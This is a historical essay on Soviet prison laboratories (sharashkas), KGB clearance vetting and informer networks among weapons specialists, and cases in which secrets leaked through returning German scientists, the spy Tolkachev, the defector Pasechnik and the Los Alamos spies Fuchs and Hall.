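One method used a vocoder, a device that measures how strong a voice is in each of several frequency bands, many times a second. The sender's machine enciphers these measurements, and the receiver's machine deciphers them to build an artificial voice. That voice has to be intelligible, so Solzhenitsyn ran tests in which listeners wrote down the syllables they heard over the line. Kopelev studied how to recognise a speaker from recordings, and the police asked him to help identify a man who had telephoned the American embassy. Marfino later became an ordinary research institute for secure communications. Free engineers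 worked there both with the prisoners and after them, so it is hard to say how much the prisoners contributed to its equipment.

A few prisoners also worked for the atomic project. Laboratory B, which the interior ministry opened in the Urals in 1946, studied radioactive materials and the effects of radiation on living things. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, a prisoner, ran one of its two divisions.

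The bureaus worked mainly for the military until the order of November 1949 extended their work to civilian research, particularly in remote regions. The order, part of the third wave that Siddiqi describes, let the ministry use its latest supply of imprisoned specialists.

The expansion lasted less than four years. A decree of 30 March 1953 abolished the Fourth Special Department, within a month of Stalin's death and while Beria was still in power. Reznikova lists one bureau, attached to a mica research institute near Leningrad, that continued under the interior ministry until 1955. Some inmates had already become free employees and kept doing the same work. In Kazan, a new research centre seems to have replaced the gunpowder bureau in about 1948. It first used the old bureau's name, and many of its employees were former prisoners.

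### What the survivors wrote

Much of what people believe about the prison laboratories comes from inmates who survived, most of whom had escaped the worst camps because someone valued their skills. Engineers who died in Kolyma left no comparable books, so the survivors' memoirs are likely to make the system look more humane and more successful than it was for specialists as a group.

The writers also had their own loyalties and aims. The main first-hand account of Tupolev's bureau is a memoir by Leonid Kerber, who was a prisoner there. Iofe Center's *Kerber Leonid Lvovich* records that he became Tupolev's deputy for aircraft equipment. His memoir is valuable on daily life in the bureau, but he was writing about a man he had worked under for much of his career. Solzhenitsyn wrote a novel about conscience, in which brilliant prisoners argue about whether they should help Stalin at all, and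 readers may come away thinking that the prisoners spent more of the day arguing about this than doing engineering.

Mukhin (2006), in *Авиапромышленность СССР в 1921-1941 годах*, a history of the Soviet aircraft industry, writes that censorship kept the prison bureaus out of the standard work on Soviet aircraft design. He compares most biographies of the great designers to lives of the saints, because they carefully play down anything unflattering. Western writers had to piece the story together from outside the country. Siddiqi (2008), in *Soviet rocket man was known in West*, describes the early literature on Korolev as incomplete and often full of mistakes.

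Archival records correct some of this, but the officials who wrote them had careers to protect. When the head of the Fourth Special Department praised Glushko's team for solving an entirely new problem, he was also praising his own department. Nuriev, who wrote for the 75th anniversary of the Soviet victory, tends to accept such praise uncritically.

### Did coercion work?

Lateral calls the prison laboratories "a stunning success". Its main evidence is an NKVD report on twenty of the prisoners' weapons projects, twelve of which went into mass production. Besides the Pe-2, the bureaus' products included a twin naval gun turret and an anti-tank gun from Leningrad. Leon Theremin, who invented the electronic instrument named after him, built a listening device that the Soviets hid in a gift to the American ambassador.

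Twelve out of twenty can't be read as a success rate, however, because the list includes only projects that, by Lateral's own description, had come to fruition. The NKVD compiled the list and had every reason to choose favorable examples. The list also doesn't show what the same people would have built if the police had left them alone. The Il-2, the most widely produced Soviet aircraft of the war, came from Sergei Ilyushin's design bureau, whose staff were not prisoners. Factories built about three times as many Il-2s as Pe-2s.

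Some designers never reached a prison bureau. An executioner shot the aircraft designer Konstantin Kalinin in the back of the head in an NKVD prison in Voronezh on 22 October 1938. *Konstantin Kalinin in memoriam* (2008), a post on an aviation history forum, adds that he was number 18 of 52 people on a death list signed by Stalin. Chelpan and the heads of the rocket institute died in the same purge. The Soviet state had trained these people or paid for their research, and it lost any further work from them.

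Fear does explain why prisoners accepted the work, and it still does in Russia. In 2024 a court there sentenced the physicist Aleksandr Shiplyuk, the director of an institute that studies hypersonic flight, to 15 years for treason. He works in a prison sewing shop. T-invariant's *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly written to the authorities proposing secret research centres like the old sharashkas. His proposals have had no result. A colleague at his institute thinks the state has no interest in paying for such centres, but understands why a scientist would rather do research than sew mittens.

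Fear is a less convincing explanation for good designs. The Kazan engineers had spent their careers on engines, many Soviet citizens wanted to help defeat Germany, and a bureau gave the engineers colleagues who understood the work. These motives are hard to separate from the wish to go home. But Tupolev and Korolev did some of their best work after their release, so neither needed a prison to be productive.

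The type of work probably mattered as well, because some results were easier for officials to check than others. Harrison notes in *The Market for Inventions* that the officials who managed Soviet military research knew less about it than the designers did, which made it hard to judge the designers. Test flights partly solved this problem for aircraft, but medical research in the camps had no such test. *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* argues that imprisoned scientists had to produce work that pleased the camp administrators, and so kept quiet about the starvation and forced labour around their patients.

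The bureaus also influenced Soviet science after they closed. Siddiqi finds that their former inmates dominated military research during the Cold War, and that some came to favour the secrecy, strict hierarchy and coercion they had lived under. Korolev's rockets put the first satellite and the first man into orbit. But Siddiqi (2014) recounts in *Fighting Each Other* that participants and historians repeatedly pointed to his bitter quarrel with Glushko when they tried to explain the failure of the Soviet Moon rocket.

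The arrests are more instructive than the prison design bureaus for someone who wants to prevent a technology. The purge of the rocket institute killed its leaders and took two of its best engineers away from their projects. According to War on the Rocks, Soviet rocketry then stagnated while Germany advanced rapidly. The purge was only one reason for this gap, since Germany was also spending far more on large missiles. Work continued despite the purge, and the remaining engineers flew Korolev's glider without him.

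## How did the security police watch specialists at work?

By the mid-1950s the state had closed its prison laboratories, and its weapons specialists went home after work, some of them in fenced towns. The security police now had to keep track of them without locking them up. They vetted people for clearance, made secret papers pass through the First Department, recruited informers among the staff and investigated anything that disrupted the plan. They watched a few leading physicists much more closely, with hidden microphones as well as informers.

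Most of what historians know about how the KGB watched specialists at work comes from KGB files held outside Russia. *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* (Lezina, 2020) traces the KGB's secrecy rules from the late 1950s to the late 1980s and how local offices applied them. *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy* (Harrison and Zaksauskienė, 2014) concentrates on Soviet Lithuania, for which the KGB archive is open and the figures are unusually good.

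### Clearance

Clearance came in grades. Form 1 gave access to papers "of special importance", Form 2 to top-secret papers and Form 3 to secret ones. The government added Form 4 in 1965, the only grade that did not need the KGB's approval.

Each institute or factory drew up a list of the jobs that required Form 1 or 2 clearance, and the KGB had to agree to it. Managers could fill those jobs only with people who had clearance. Engineers needed it, and so did typists and laboratory assistants who handled secret papers.

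The personnel department collected a candidate's life story, a questionnaire and a list of close relatives. The First Department made an initial check and sent the papers to the KGB. For Forms 1 and 2, officers searched security and police files for the previous five years, wherever the candidate had lived or worked. For Form 3, they went back one year. If the candidate or a relative had travelled abroad on business, or had family or acquaintances in a capitalist country, they also consulted the foreign intelligence service's files. Some habits led to a deeper check, such as changing jobs often, moving from one defence plant to another, or writing to foreigners without an obvious reason.

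Rules issued in 1972 listed whom to refuse, including former emigrants, people convicted of serious crimes against the state, and people who stayed in touch with close relatives convicted of such crimes. The list also covered anyone who wrote to family in the West or met foreigners outside work. Officials could make exceptions in these cases, but the KGB could also refuse anyone it considered undesirable, without giving the employer a reason.

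A rejected candidate was not supposed to learn that the KGB was responsible, so the manager had to invent another explanation, such as poor performance. But former employees' memoirs and interviews suggest that most people knew who made the decision.

Specialists who passed vetting signed a secrecy pledge and were vetted again if they married. From 1972 they also needed a new clearance if a close relative went abroad. An engineer could lose a career because a sister applied to emigrate. Lezina compares this to taking hostages, since each family member depended on the others' good behaviour.

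KGB vetting covered many people who knew nothing secret, and it became a loyalty test for a large part of the skilled workforce. By the mid-1980s the KGB was making up to 2.5 million checks a year across the country. Its leaders had been calling for fewer checks since the late 1950s, but the official list of state secrets grew from 12 sections in 1926 to 146 in 1980. In February 1988 the KGB found that more than 70 percent of specialists with Form 1 or 2 clearance never came into contact with a state secret. In the Ulyanovsk region, about a quarter of the people on file had no connection with secret work, and officers destroyed 7,860 of their 30,000 cards. In 1988 the KGB also stopped approving most Form 3 clearances, after its own newsletter had called the vetting useless.

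### The First Department

A cleared engineer could get a secret document only from the staff of the First Department. Most of these staff were employees of the plant, according to Lezina, though many Soviet citizens assumed they were KGB officers. The security police had to approve the appointment of each department's chief.

Defence plants usually had a KGB officer in management, called the deputy director for "regime", meaning the security rules. He supervised the First Department, the guards, the encryption office and the fire service. The government created this post at nuclear sites in 1947 and extended it to missile plants in 1955 and all other defence plants in 1963. The deputy director could recruit his own informers. A second KGB officer, who was responsible for the plant but not on its staff, ran others.

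The KGB also liked to recruit informers inside the First Departments. In 1972 its head of counter-intelligence complained that these informers were of little help in catching spies, because people who worked with secrets could not travel abroad or mix with foreigners. Local officers kept recruiting them despite his complaint.

### Informers

Informers were either agents, who signed an agreement and received a code name, or trusted persons, who signed nothing. *Watching, Listening and Learning* (Hornsby 2025), a study of the Lithuanian network in the 1950s and 1960s, reports about 5,400 informers of both kinds in 1959 and about 10,000 ten years later, in a republic of three million people. One KGB officer might handle a dozen agents, giving them tasks and collecting their reports.

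The KGB spread its agents very unevenly in Lithuania, and scientists as such were evidently not its main worry. Among the 20,000 workers at the port of Klaipėda, where sailors might try to escape abroad, it had more than 130 agents, or about one for every 150 workers. Kaunas Polytechnic had 20 for more than 9,000 students and staff, or about one for every 460. In 1963 Vilnius State University had 17 agents. Five were in the medical faculty and four in history and philosophy, but physics and mathematics had only one, and so did chemistry.

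The 239 informers in defence plants and other secure workplaces in 1968 were well suited to the job. The typical informer was an engineer with a degree, aged 25 to 50, who had been informing for five to fifteen years. Such an informer could follow a technical conversation and had an ordinary reason to be in the room. Officers had used compromising evidence to force only five of the 239 to cooperate. Hornsby finds that blackmailed informers repeatedly proved unreliable, so this group was probably more dependable.

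Informers' reports rarely led straight to an arrest, and courts generally could not use them as evidence. Officers used them to decide where to search or plant a microphone. They also called people in for "preventive talks", where an officer repeated what the person had said in private and warned him to stop. The officers wanted him to leave believing that the KGB heard everything. These talks allowed a small staff to frighten many more people than it could follow.

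Much of what informers reported had nothing to do with technical secrets. In 1985 the head of the Vilnius city KGB said that 85 percent of the reports his industrial officers had checked concerned "ideological sabotage", such as nationalist remarks, contacts with the church and underground video showings. The following year, the KGB in Ukraine opened 285 preliminary case files on anti-Soviet propaganda and 10 on espionage. These figures reflect what officers worked on rather than how much spying took place.

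### Unplanned events

The KGB also investigated unplanned events. The method dated from 1931, when the OGPU asked its local offices for both monthly statistics and accounts of unusual incidents. When local officials asked why Moscow needed both, an OGPU official explained that the statistics showed what was normal in a district, so that anything abnormal would stand out. In 1968 a KGB officer in Vilnius was still telling his colleagues to look for "anomalous" processes.

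In practice the security police looked into burnt hayricks, late trains and broken machines. The cause was usually an accident, carelessness or a private grudge. When workers at a brickworks near Šiauliai went on strike in February 1968, the KGB traced the trouble to unpaid bonuses. Output had fallen because of fuel shortages, frozen raw materials and bad organisation, and the workers had no showers. A year later, workers at a factory in the Ukmergė district stopped work after it cut their piece rates. A Captain Ivanov listened to both sides, decided that the managers were right but should have made the change more gradually, and recommended that everyone go back to work. The strike's leaders still faced punishment.

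Officers found it hard to tell whether these measures kept the economy safe. The head of the Lithuanian department that watched industry reported that his staff had found no serious hostile acts at the republic's facilities in 1966. He had no way to tell whether they had deterred saboteurs or there had never been any.

### Lithuania in numbers

The third department of Lithuania's KGB counter-intelligence service handled clearances, secret papers and secure workplaces. Harrison and Zaksauskienė compiled the figures below from its files and from the work of Lithuanian historians.

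| Item | Year | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Officers in the department | 1966 | 26 |
| Secure facilities | 1968 | 107 |
| Informers working for the department | 1968 | 239 |
| Clearances issued, all grades | 1973 | 4,257 |
| People with top-secret clearance | 1979 | 14,000 |

About a third of the 107 facilities did research or made advanced equipment, including radar and electronic components. The rest included power stations, railway lines and the state bank. On average, each officer looked after four facilities, and each facility had just over two informers.

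Dividing the 14,000 people with top-secret clearance by the number of watchers gives one officer for about every 540 people and one informer for about every 59. Both ratios are rough because the figures come from different years. Cleared staff at the most important plants grew by about 10 percent a year in the 1960s, so in 1968 there were probably far fewer than 14,000 people with top-secret clearance, and each watcher had fewer to cover.

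But the officers were also responsible for airports, civil defence, visits by foreigners, and people cleared only at the lower "secret" grade. Harrison (2013), in *Accounting for Secrets*, estimates that about 27,000 people held clearances of all grades in 1979, which would mean one officer for every 1,040. Informers from other departments may have helped, and the KGB placed eight to ten reserve officers inside the secure facilities. Even allowing generously for all this, an officer could not have known most of the cleared people personally.

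Lithuania had no closed nuclear city, and none of its plants was on the official lists of the most sensitive sites. Rules were stricter at the listed sites, where from 1960 every employee needed KGB clearance, even those who never saw a secret document. Under a 1969 order, officers opened all letters that employees and their neighbours sent abroad, and some of those they sent within the country. Surveillance must have been much heavier in Sarov or Ozersk than in Vilnius, but nobody has published comparable counts for the nuclear cities.

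In 1973 the Lithuanian KGB refused about 7 percent of applications for clearance. If the 4,257 clearances were the other 93 percent, it turned down about 320 people that year. Harrison compares this with American figures for 2011, when several agencies refused no more than 1.2 percent of applicants, while the CIA refused over 5 percent and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, refused 8 percent. Lithuania's refusal rate for work in factories and railways was therefore close to that of American intelligence agencies. The rate leaves out people who never applied because they expected to fail. Grybkauskas argues in *State-Security Clearance as an Instrument of Social Control* that the system held back the careers of people the KGB considered politically unreliable.

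One of the secure facilities, the Nuklon plant in Šiauliai, made microchips, and more than half of its orders came from the defence ministry. In 1986 about 30 percent of its roughly 4,200 employees held KGB-approved clearances. Only 68 people, about one in sixty, had Form 1 or 2, the clearances for the plant's more important secrets. In 1974, when the plant was about a third of that size, 76 people had them.

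### How the KGB picked its suspects

Officers decided whom to distrust mainly by searching the files for compromising evidence, or *kompromat*. In December 1972 the KGB in the town of Panevėžys sent Vilnius lists of 176 people on whom it held such evidence. Most had applied to travel abroad or held responsible jobs. Harrison and Zaksauskienė sorted the 321 items of evidence by whether each was old or recent and whether the person had any control over it.

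Just over half of the items, 167, concerned circumstances in the distant past that the person could not have changed. Some people had been born into the pre-war elite. Others had relatives who had fled the country or been deported by the Soviet authorities. Another 65 items concerned present circumstances, most often a relative abroad, and 55 concerned things the person had done long ago. Only 34 items, each about a different person, concerned something recent that the person had chosen to do, such as going to church or criticising the government.

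Having a relative abroad was a reason to refuse someone permission to travel, so a specialist who wanted to visit his brother in Germany could be refused because his brother lived there.

Looking at family history made some sense. A survey of Soviet refugees by the social scientists Alex Inkeles and Raymond Bauer found that the strongest predictor of hostility to the system was having been arrested by the secret police or having a relative who had been. The police therefore had good reason to suspect families they had harmed, although their own arrests had created many of these suspects.

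The lists cannot show how well the method worked, because they include only people who had some mark against them. Anyone listed who had done nothing wrong recently was there because of something older or a family connection. The 34 people with recent offences were less likely than the others to have been in prison, and more likely to belong to the party or its youth league. The two groups were therefore bound to differ, and the difference is not evidence that the KGB suspected the wrong people.

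### How managers got round the rules

Lithuania's managers needed skilled people, many of whom had incriminating information in their files. In 1988 the KGB counted 18,000 residents who had served sentences for crimes against the state and more than 65,000 who had returned from deportation. The KGB had to be flexible, and about 600 of the 12,000 people with Form 1 or 2 clearance (5 percent) had received it despite such information.

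Managers also put forward candidates whom the KGB thought obviously unsuitable. Because vetting was slow, some let newly promoted staff read secret correspondence before the KGB had decided whether to clear them. Managers did not always act on a refusal, either. The Panevėžys lists include ten people who still held senior jobs that required clearance after the KGB had refused it.

The director of Elfa, a Vilnius factory that made small electric motors and magnetic recorders, was especially stubborn. KGB officers told him several times to remove employees they considered politically unreliable, but he did not want to because they would have been hard to replace. He took advantage of turnover among the officers responsible for his factory to keep putting the matter off, in one case for almost twenty years.

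Managers had a legal excuse to hesitate when someone lost clearance. The loss was not grounds for dismissal, so a manager had to find another pretext or move the person to non-secret work. These disputes also seem to have done no lasting damage to directors' careers. Harrison and Zaksauskienė conclude that failing to meet the production plan was worse for a director than failing on security. They found no sign that anyone bribed the officers.

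Fear had clearly declined since 1948, when Beria's committee reprimanded the director of Chelyabinsk-40 over a single conversation about a transfer. But Elfa made electric motors, and the director of a plutonium plant like Chelyabinsk-40 might not have got away with a twenty-year delay even in the 1970s.

### The watch on leading physicists

The state paid much closer attention to the people who designed its bombs. Under Stalin, Beria relied on his own representatives at the nuclear sites, such as General Tkachenko. Some leading physicists also had personal guards. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that armed KGB officers, known as "secretaries", accompanied him in the mid-1950s. Their job was to protect him and to prevent undesirable contacts.

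In the early 1960s the KGB's leaders told local offices to identify the major scientists who needed "protection" from foreign intelligence. Officers were to look for improper behaviour and study the people around the scientists.

The KGB's file on Lev Landau shows how much this kind of surveillance could reveal. Landau, one of the world's best theoretical physicists, worked at an institute in Moscow, outside the closed cities. The NKVD arrested him in the late 1930s and released him after a year because of his scientific standing. *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2008), a study of the atomic programme's archives, finds that he made important contributions to reactor theory and to the calculations for the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs.

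On 19 December 1957 the KGB completed a report on Landau for the party's Central Committee. The Bukovsky Archive published an English translation, *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017), but describes it as unverified, so the exact wording is uncertain. The KGB monitored Landau with listening devices and many informers, at least one of whom he trusted. Its officers could quote, by date, what he had said to friends in his flat. He had called the Soviet system fascist, admired the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and discussed whether the army might overthrow the government.

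The officers also knew what he thought of weapons work. In 1952 he had said that a reasonable person should stay as far from it as possible, but should be careful about how to refuse. In January 1953, during a period of official antisemitism, he told a friend that he did secret work only because he was Jewish and it gave him some influence. He described himself as "an educated slave". He may have exaggerated his reluctance to friends, and the KGB acknowledged that he carried out his tasks in good faith.

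In March 1955 the atomic official Avraami Zavenyagin asked Landau to return to secret projects. Landau persuaded him that he was not the right person, but agreed to give occasional advice. He then told an acquaintance that he had no intention of doing so. The acquaintance was an informer, and the KGB knew by 9 April. Officials could now see that Landau's offer was insincere, but this did not help them get more physics from him.

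Landau also wanted to travel. The microphones picked up his conversations with his colleague Evgeny Lifshitz about whether the authorities feared he would defect. Landau agreed that he could find work in many countries. In May 1957 the American physicist Victor Weisskopf came to Moscow for a conference, and Landau gave him a list of Soviet scientists to invite to the United States, including several who did secret work. According to the KGB, Landau also told Weisskopf that Igor Tamm had worked on the calculations for the atomic and hydrogen bombs, and that Landau himself had done so to a lesser extent.

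An ordinary engineer could have gone to prison for telling a foreigner this. The KGB's report on Landau recommended no punishment. He kept his post and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1962.

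## Did the controls stop specialists from leaving, leaking or dissenting?

Very few weapons specialists got out of the Soviet Union, which controlled its borders far more tightly than conversation. Landau, for example, could give an American visitor a list of secret scientists in Moscow, but he could not leave for the United States himself. The state was less successful at keeping specialists' secrets from foreign intelligence services. It also failed to keep Andrei Sakharov quiet, although he had spent eighteen years at Arzamas-16.

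### Permission to leave

Soviet citizens needed state approval for every trip abroad. They had to get a passport for foreign travel and an exit visa. Someone travelling for work also needed a reference from his employer, the party's agreement and a KGB check. People who wanted to emigrate applied to the interior ministry's visa office, usually with an invitation from a relative in Israel.

The office could refuse anyone who knew state secrets or had once known them. The applicant then had to wait, away from secret work, until his knowledge was supposed to be out of date. Officials often mentioned five or ten years, but they could extend the wait without explaining why. A Soviet law set a normal limit of five years only in May 1991. Vladimir Slepak, a Moscow radio engineer, applied in 1970 and left in 1987.

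Refusing people exit visas because they had done secret work could reveal where that work was done. Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer specialist who had been waiting for a visa since 1973, helped to compile lists of others in his position and where they had worked. In November 1976 Robert Toth, an American newspaper reporter, used this kind of information to write about which institutes did secret work. A Soviet court sentenced Shcharansky to 13 years for treason in 1978.

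Exit controls mostly held back people who had nothing to do with weapons. The KGB lists from Panevėžys, a Lithuanian town of 73,000, include 96 people whom officials had refused permission to travel. Harrison and Zaksauskienė also report that no more than 20,000 people a year travelled between Lithuania and the capitalist and developing countries. A weapons specialist who wanted to leave therefore faced a border already closed to almost everyone, and his clearance gave officials another reason to refuse him.

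No one has publicly identified a weapon designer from Sarov or Snezhinsk who defected before 1991, though the two institutes employed thousands of people over several decades. But Western governments can keep a defector's identity secret for a very long time, and the KGB's central archive is still closed. The designers also rarely went abroad or met foreigners, so they had little chance to defect, and the lack of known cases is better evidence that the border was tightly controlled than that the designers were loyal.

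Other parts of the nuclear programme did lose people to defection. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a once-secret CIA article by Lowenhaupt, describes two defectors by code name. "Gong", who defected in 1949, had worked on the porous metal membranes used to enrich uranium and had visited a secret laboratory in Moscow. "Icarus", who defected in 1950, was an interior ministry colonel. He had arranged supplies for the atomic project in Moscow and then for the Soviet uranium mines in East Germany, and he knew many of the project's officials personally.

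### The Germans who went home

The Soviet Union also tried cooling-off periods on foreigners, and Western intelligence recorded the results. After the war it brought in thousands of German specialists, many of them against their will. Wernher von Braun and most of his senior colleagues on the V-2 missile had already surrendered to the Americans, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. In one night in October 1946, Soviet forces rounded up about 2,300 of the specialists still in the Soviet zone of Germany and sent them to the Soviet Union with their families.

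Soviet officials had seen the danger before that night. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* describes a letter of May 1946 in which an artillery officer complained to the security police that the rocket programme let Germans see Soviet plans for the next generation of missiles. That August the armaments minister ordered the creation of a separate branch of the main rocket institute on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north of Moscow. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the branch was meant to employ the Germans while keeping them away from everyone else's work.

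Nearly all the German rocket specialists were on the island by June 1948. They kept proposing missiles, but none of their projects got beyond a preliminary design, and officials gave them less and less to do. RussianSpaceWeb reports that by 1953 most had not worked on rockets for years. Most went home in 1952, but their leader, Helmut Gröttrup, had to wait until November 1953 because officials worried that he would move to West Germany.

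The nuclear specialists did more valuable work. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, credits them with important help in making uranium metal and enriching uranium, for which several won Stalin Prizes. They did not design the bomb. From about 1952 most of them served their cooling-off period near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea.

Throughout these years, censors cut the Germans' letters heavily, and every envelope gave the same Moscow post-office box as the return address. British and American analysts intercepted the letters by the hundred. One group of biophysicists, led by Hans Born, wrote a great deal about the weather. In 1951 British analysts compared the group's descriptions with weather charts for the same days, and after about a dozen comparisons only one stretch of the Urals still matched the letters.

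A letter from Rintelen narrowed the search. He had spent a day in a city with an underground railway, which at the time could only have been Moscow. Two days later he reached a large town, where he stayed overnight before a five-hour train journey and a two-hour bus ride. The analysts checked the railway timetables and concluded that he had taken the bus from Kyshtym. Valsky later took a bus from there too, in 1953.

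Born's group worked in Laboratory B at Sungul, where the prisoner Timofeev-Ressovsky ran a division. Oleynikov, who worked at Snezhinsk, records that the second bomb-design institute later absorbed the laboratory. British intelligence had therefore found the area four years before the Soviet government set up the institute there.

Some secrets got out without help from any specialist. The CIA obtained a shipping document for three railway wagons of calcium, sent from a chemical plant in East Germany to a post-office box at Elektrostal, near Moscow. Factories can use very pure calcium to make uranium metal. Lowenhaupt writes that the document proved Elektrostal had a uranium factory. It also convinced analysts that the Soviet Union was trying to build a large reactor to make plutonium.

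The last of the nuclear scientists returned to East Germany in April 1955, and Western intelligence services had plans ready to lure them further west. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate, and several other leaders did not respond, but many of their subordinates did. Nikolaus Riehl, the Soviet Union's most decorated German expert on uranium metal, also responded once he learned that he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize.

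The interrogators particularly wanted to find the plant that enriched uranium for Soviet bombs. Former prisoners of war who had worked with the scientists knew it only as "Kefirstadt". Hertz and two colleagues had invented the name in 1948, when they spent more than a month there trying to fix the plant. Nobody had told them what the place was called, so they named it after the kefir, a fermented milk drink, that the staff served them every day. The scientists who came back in 1955 helped identify the place as Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of the closed city of Novouralsk. They also described the plant's membranes, including how much nickel mesh the factory wasted in making them.

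About 3,000 German specialists returned from the Soviet Union between 1949 and 1958, according to Paul Maddrell's doctoral thesis, *Britain's exploitation of Occupied Germany for scientific and technical intelligence*. He judges that the most valuable information they revealed was the location of the atomic plants, laboratories and uranium deposits. Their assessments of Soviet science were expert but out of date.

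American U-2 spy planes flew over many of these places in the second half of the 1950s. Fences and false addresses could not hide a site from a camera overhead, but a photograph of a large building does not show what happens inside. Lowenhaupt writes that analysts could not have understood the pictures of the uranium plants without the Germans' information.

The cooling-off period therefore made news about current projects stale, as the Soviet authorities had hoped, but it did not protect longer-lasting knowledge. The location of a uranium plant was still accurate after three years, and a good method can stay useful for decades. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, had helped to develop a light, fast centrifuge for enriching uranium. He spent two years in a transition camp in Kiev, went home in 1956 and then patented the design. American scientists raised money for him to repeat his Soviet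 experiments at the University of Virginia.

Even then, the Soviet Union kept part of the secret, because Zippe could describe the machine he had worked on but not the centrifuge plants the country went on to build. A Soviet engineer later explained that it had not challenged Zippe's patent because it wanted to hide how far ahead it was.

Keeping the German specialists away from secret work protected more secrets than making them wait to go home. The rocket engineers on Gorodomlya could not describe missiles they had never seen. The nuclear scientists could not explain a large power station at Nizhnyaya Tura, beside the closed city of Lesnoy, and the site still puzzled the CIA after they were interrogated. The first Soviet atomic test in 1949 had also surprised Western intelligence, despite the letters it had read.

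### A spy who went home for lunch

Adolf Tolkachev, a radar engineer at a military research institute in Moscow, lived about 400 metres from the American embassy. In January 1977 he handed a note to the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station. The agency ignored it because the KGB often used false volunteers to expose American officers. Tolkachev made seven approaches in fourteen months before a CIA officer telephoned him. His first proper meeting with the agency was on New Year's Day 1979.

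*Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden 2003) tells Tolkachev's story from the CIA's operational files. Royden was a retired CIA officer who admired the operation, but he includes much that is unflattering to the agency.

Tolkachev's institute let staff borrow any number of secret documents from its library as long as they returned them the same day. He carried documents home under his coat at lunchtime, while his wife and son were out, and could carry more in winter, when he wore heavier clothes. At home he clamped a camera to the back of a chair and photographed the pages, then took the documents back.

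In December 1979 Tolkachev's institute introduced a rule that could have stopped him. Anyone borrowing a secret document had to hand in their building pass at the library, and nobody could leave the building without a pass. So Tolkachev began photographing papers in the men's toilet with a miniature camera. But most of the institute's employees were women, and many needed to shop at lunchtime, when the library was shut and they could not get their passes back. They complained, and the institute dropped the rule in February 1980. That June he handed over almost 200 rolls of film, more than at any other meeting.

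The rule was back by late 1981. Tolkachev sometimes got his pass back by telling the library that his boss was reading the documents. The CIA also made him a false pass, but he used it only a few times before the institute changed the design of its passes. By the end of 1982 staff needed written permission to leave during working hours, except for lunch, and he was delivering less.

The institute also had a written record of Tolkachev's thefts. He had to sign for every document, and he needed advance permission from other institutes to see their papers. His library card listed far more documents than his job required, but apparently no one had looked at it before March 1981. That month he replaced it with a clean copy forged by the CIA, because he knew that anyone who read the original would suspect him.

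In April 1983 security staff investigated a possible leak about a fighter aircraft's targeting system and asked for a list of everyone with access to the information. Tolkachev had given that information to the CIA the month before. He drove to his country house and burned his equipment. For several days he put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss called him in, but the investigators did not catch him.

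Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA trainee, almost certainly betrayed Tolkachev to the KGB. The CIA had briefed him on Tolkachev's case before dismissing him in 1983, and he later sold information to the KGB. Aldrich Ames, a serving CIA officer, also gave the KGB Tolkachev's name in 1985. The KGB arrested Tolkachev that year, and the state executed him in 1986. American military officials had estimated in 1979 that his first deliveries alone had saved them up to five years of research.

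The KGB's habit of judging people by their family history might have identified Tolkachev as a risk. The state had executed his wife's mother in 1938 and sent her father to a labour camp, and he told the CIA that this was one of his main reasons for spying. But both parents were long dead by the 1970s, so the five-year search of police files may have missed them. He also spied despite earning nearly three times the average wage, including a 40 percent bonus for secret work.

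He had also considered open dissent. He admired Sakharov and Solzhenitsyn, and at one point he began writing leaflets. He gave up the idea because he had a top-secret clearance and expected to be "totally isolated or liquidated" on the slightest suspicion. The danger of protesting helped push him into spying instead.

Tolkachev never tried to leave the country, more because of his family's ties to home than because of border controls. The CIA offered to smuggle him and his family into Finland in a vehicle's hidden compartment, but his wife had said she would be too homesick and his son did not want to lose his friends.

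The controls did not stop Vladimir Pasechnik from leaving. He ran a Leningrad institute in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons, although the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning them. In October 1989 officials let him go to France on business, and he defected to Britain. He told British intelligence that the programme was far larger than Western governments had believed, and British and American leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to admit inspectors.

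The two men got past different controls. Tolkachev needed a home near foreigners and a lunch break. A physicist in Sarov had neither, so a closed city made this kind of leak much harder. Pasechnik needed permission to travel, which he got because he was senior enough to be useful abroad. The same could happen wherever the state sent a trusted specialist abroad.

### Los Alamos had a fence too

The United States designed its first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The laboratory had fences, guards, censored mail and a post-office box for an address. At least two physicists there still leaked the design of the plutonium bomb, each unaware that the other was doing so.

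Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. In 1945 he met a Soviet courier in nearby Santa Fe and gave him a detailed description of the bomb. Theodore Hall, who had joined the laboratory at eighteen, went to New York on leave in October 1944 and offered his help to Soviet intelligence.

Oleynikov writes that Soviet designers followed the leaked American plans for their first bomb because they knew that the design worked. When CIA analysts later questioned the returning German scientists, the mathematics the scientists had used for uranium enrichment looked familiar. The analysts checked Fuchs's wartime papers and found that it was his.

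Sarov's stricter limits on leaving are not the only possible reason that spies had more success at Los Alamos. Los Alamos scientists could go to town or take a holiday, while Sarov's first residents could leave only in an emergency. But the Soviet Union also had committed sympathisers in the West who would spy without pay, and a network of couriers to meet them. The CIA had nothing comparable near Sarov. It also had less use for a Soviet bomb design in 1949, since the Americans already had a working one.

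The evidence also differs. American codebreakers identified both men by reading wartime Soviet telegrams. Fuchs confessed in 1950. The authorities never prosecuted Hall, and the public learned what he had done only in the 1990s, when the government released the telegrams. If a scientist at Sarov spied as Hall did, his name could still be in a closed file.

### Andrei Sakharov

Sakharov moved to Arzamas-16 in 1950, and the state made him a Hero of Socialist Labour three times for his weapons work. That work also led to his first disagreements with the government. In the late 1950s he calculated how many people the fallout from nuclear tests would harm, and in 1961 and 1962 he argued unsuccessfully against particular tests. By 1966 he was also signing political letters.

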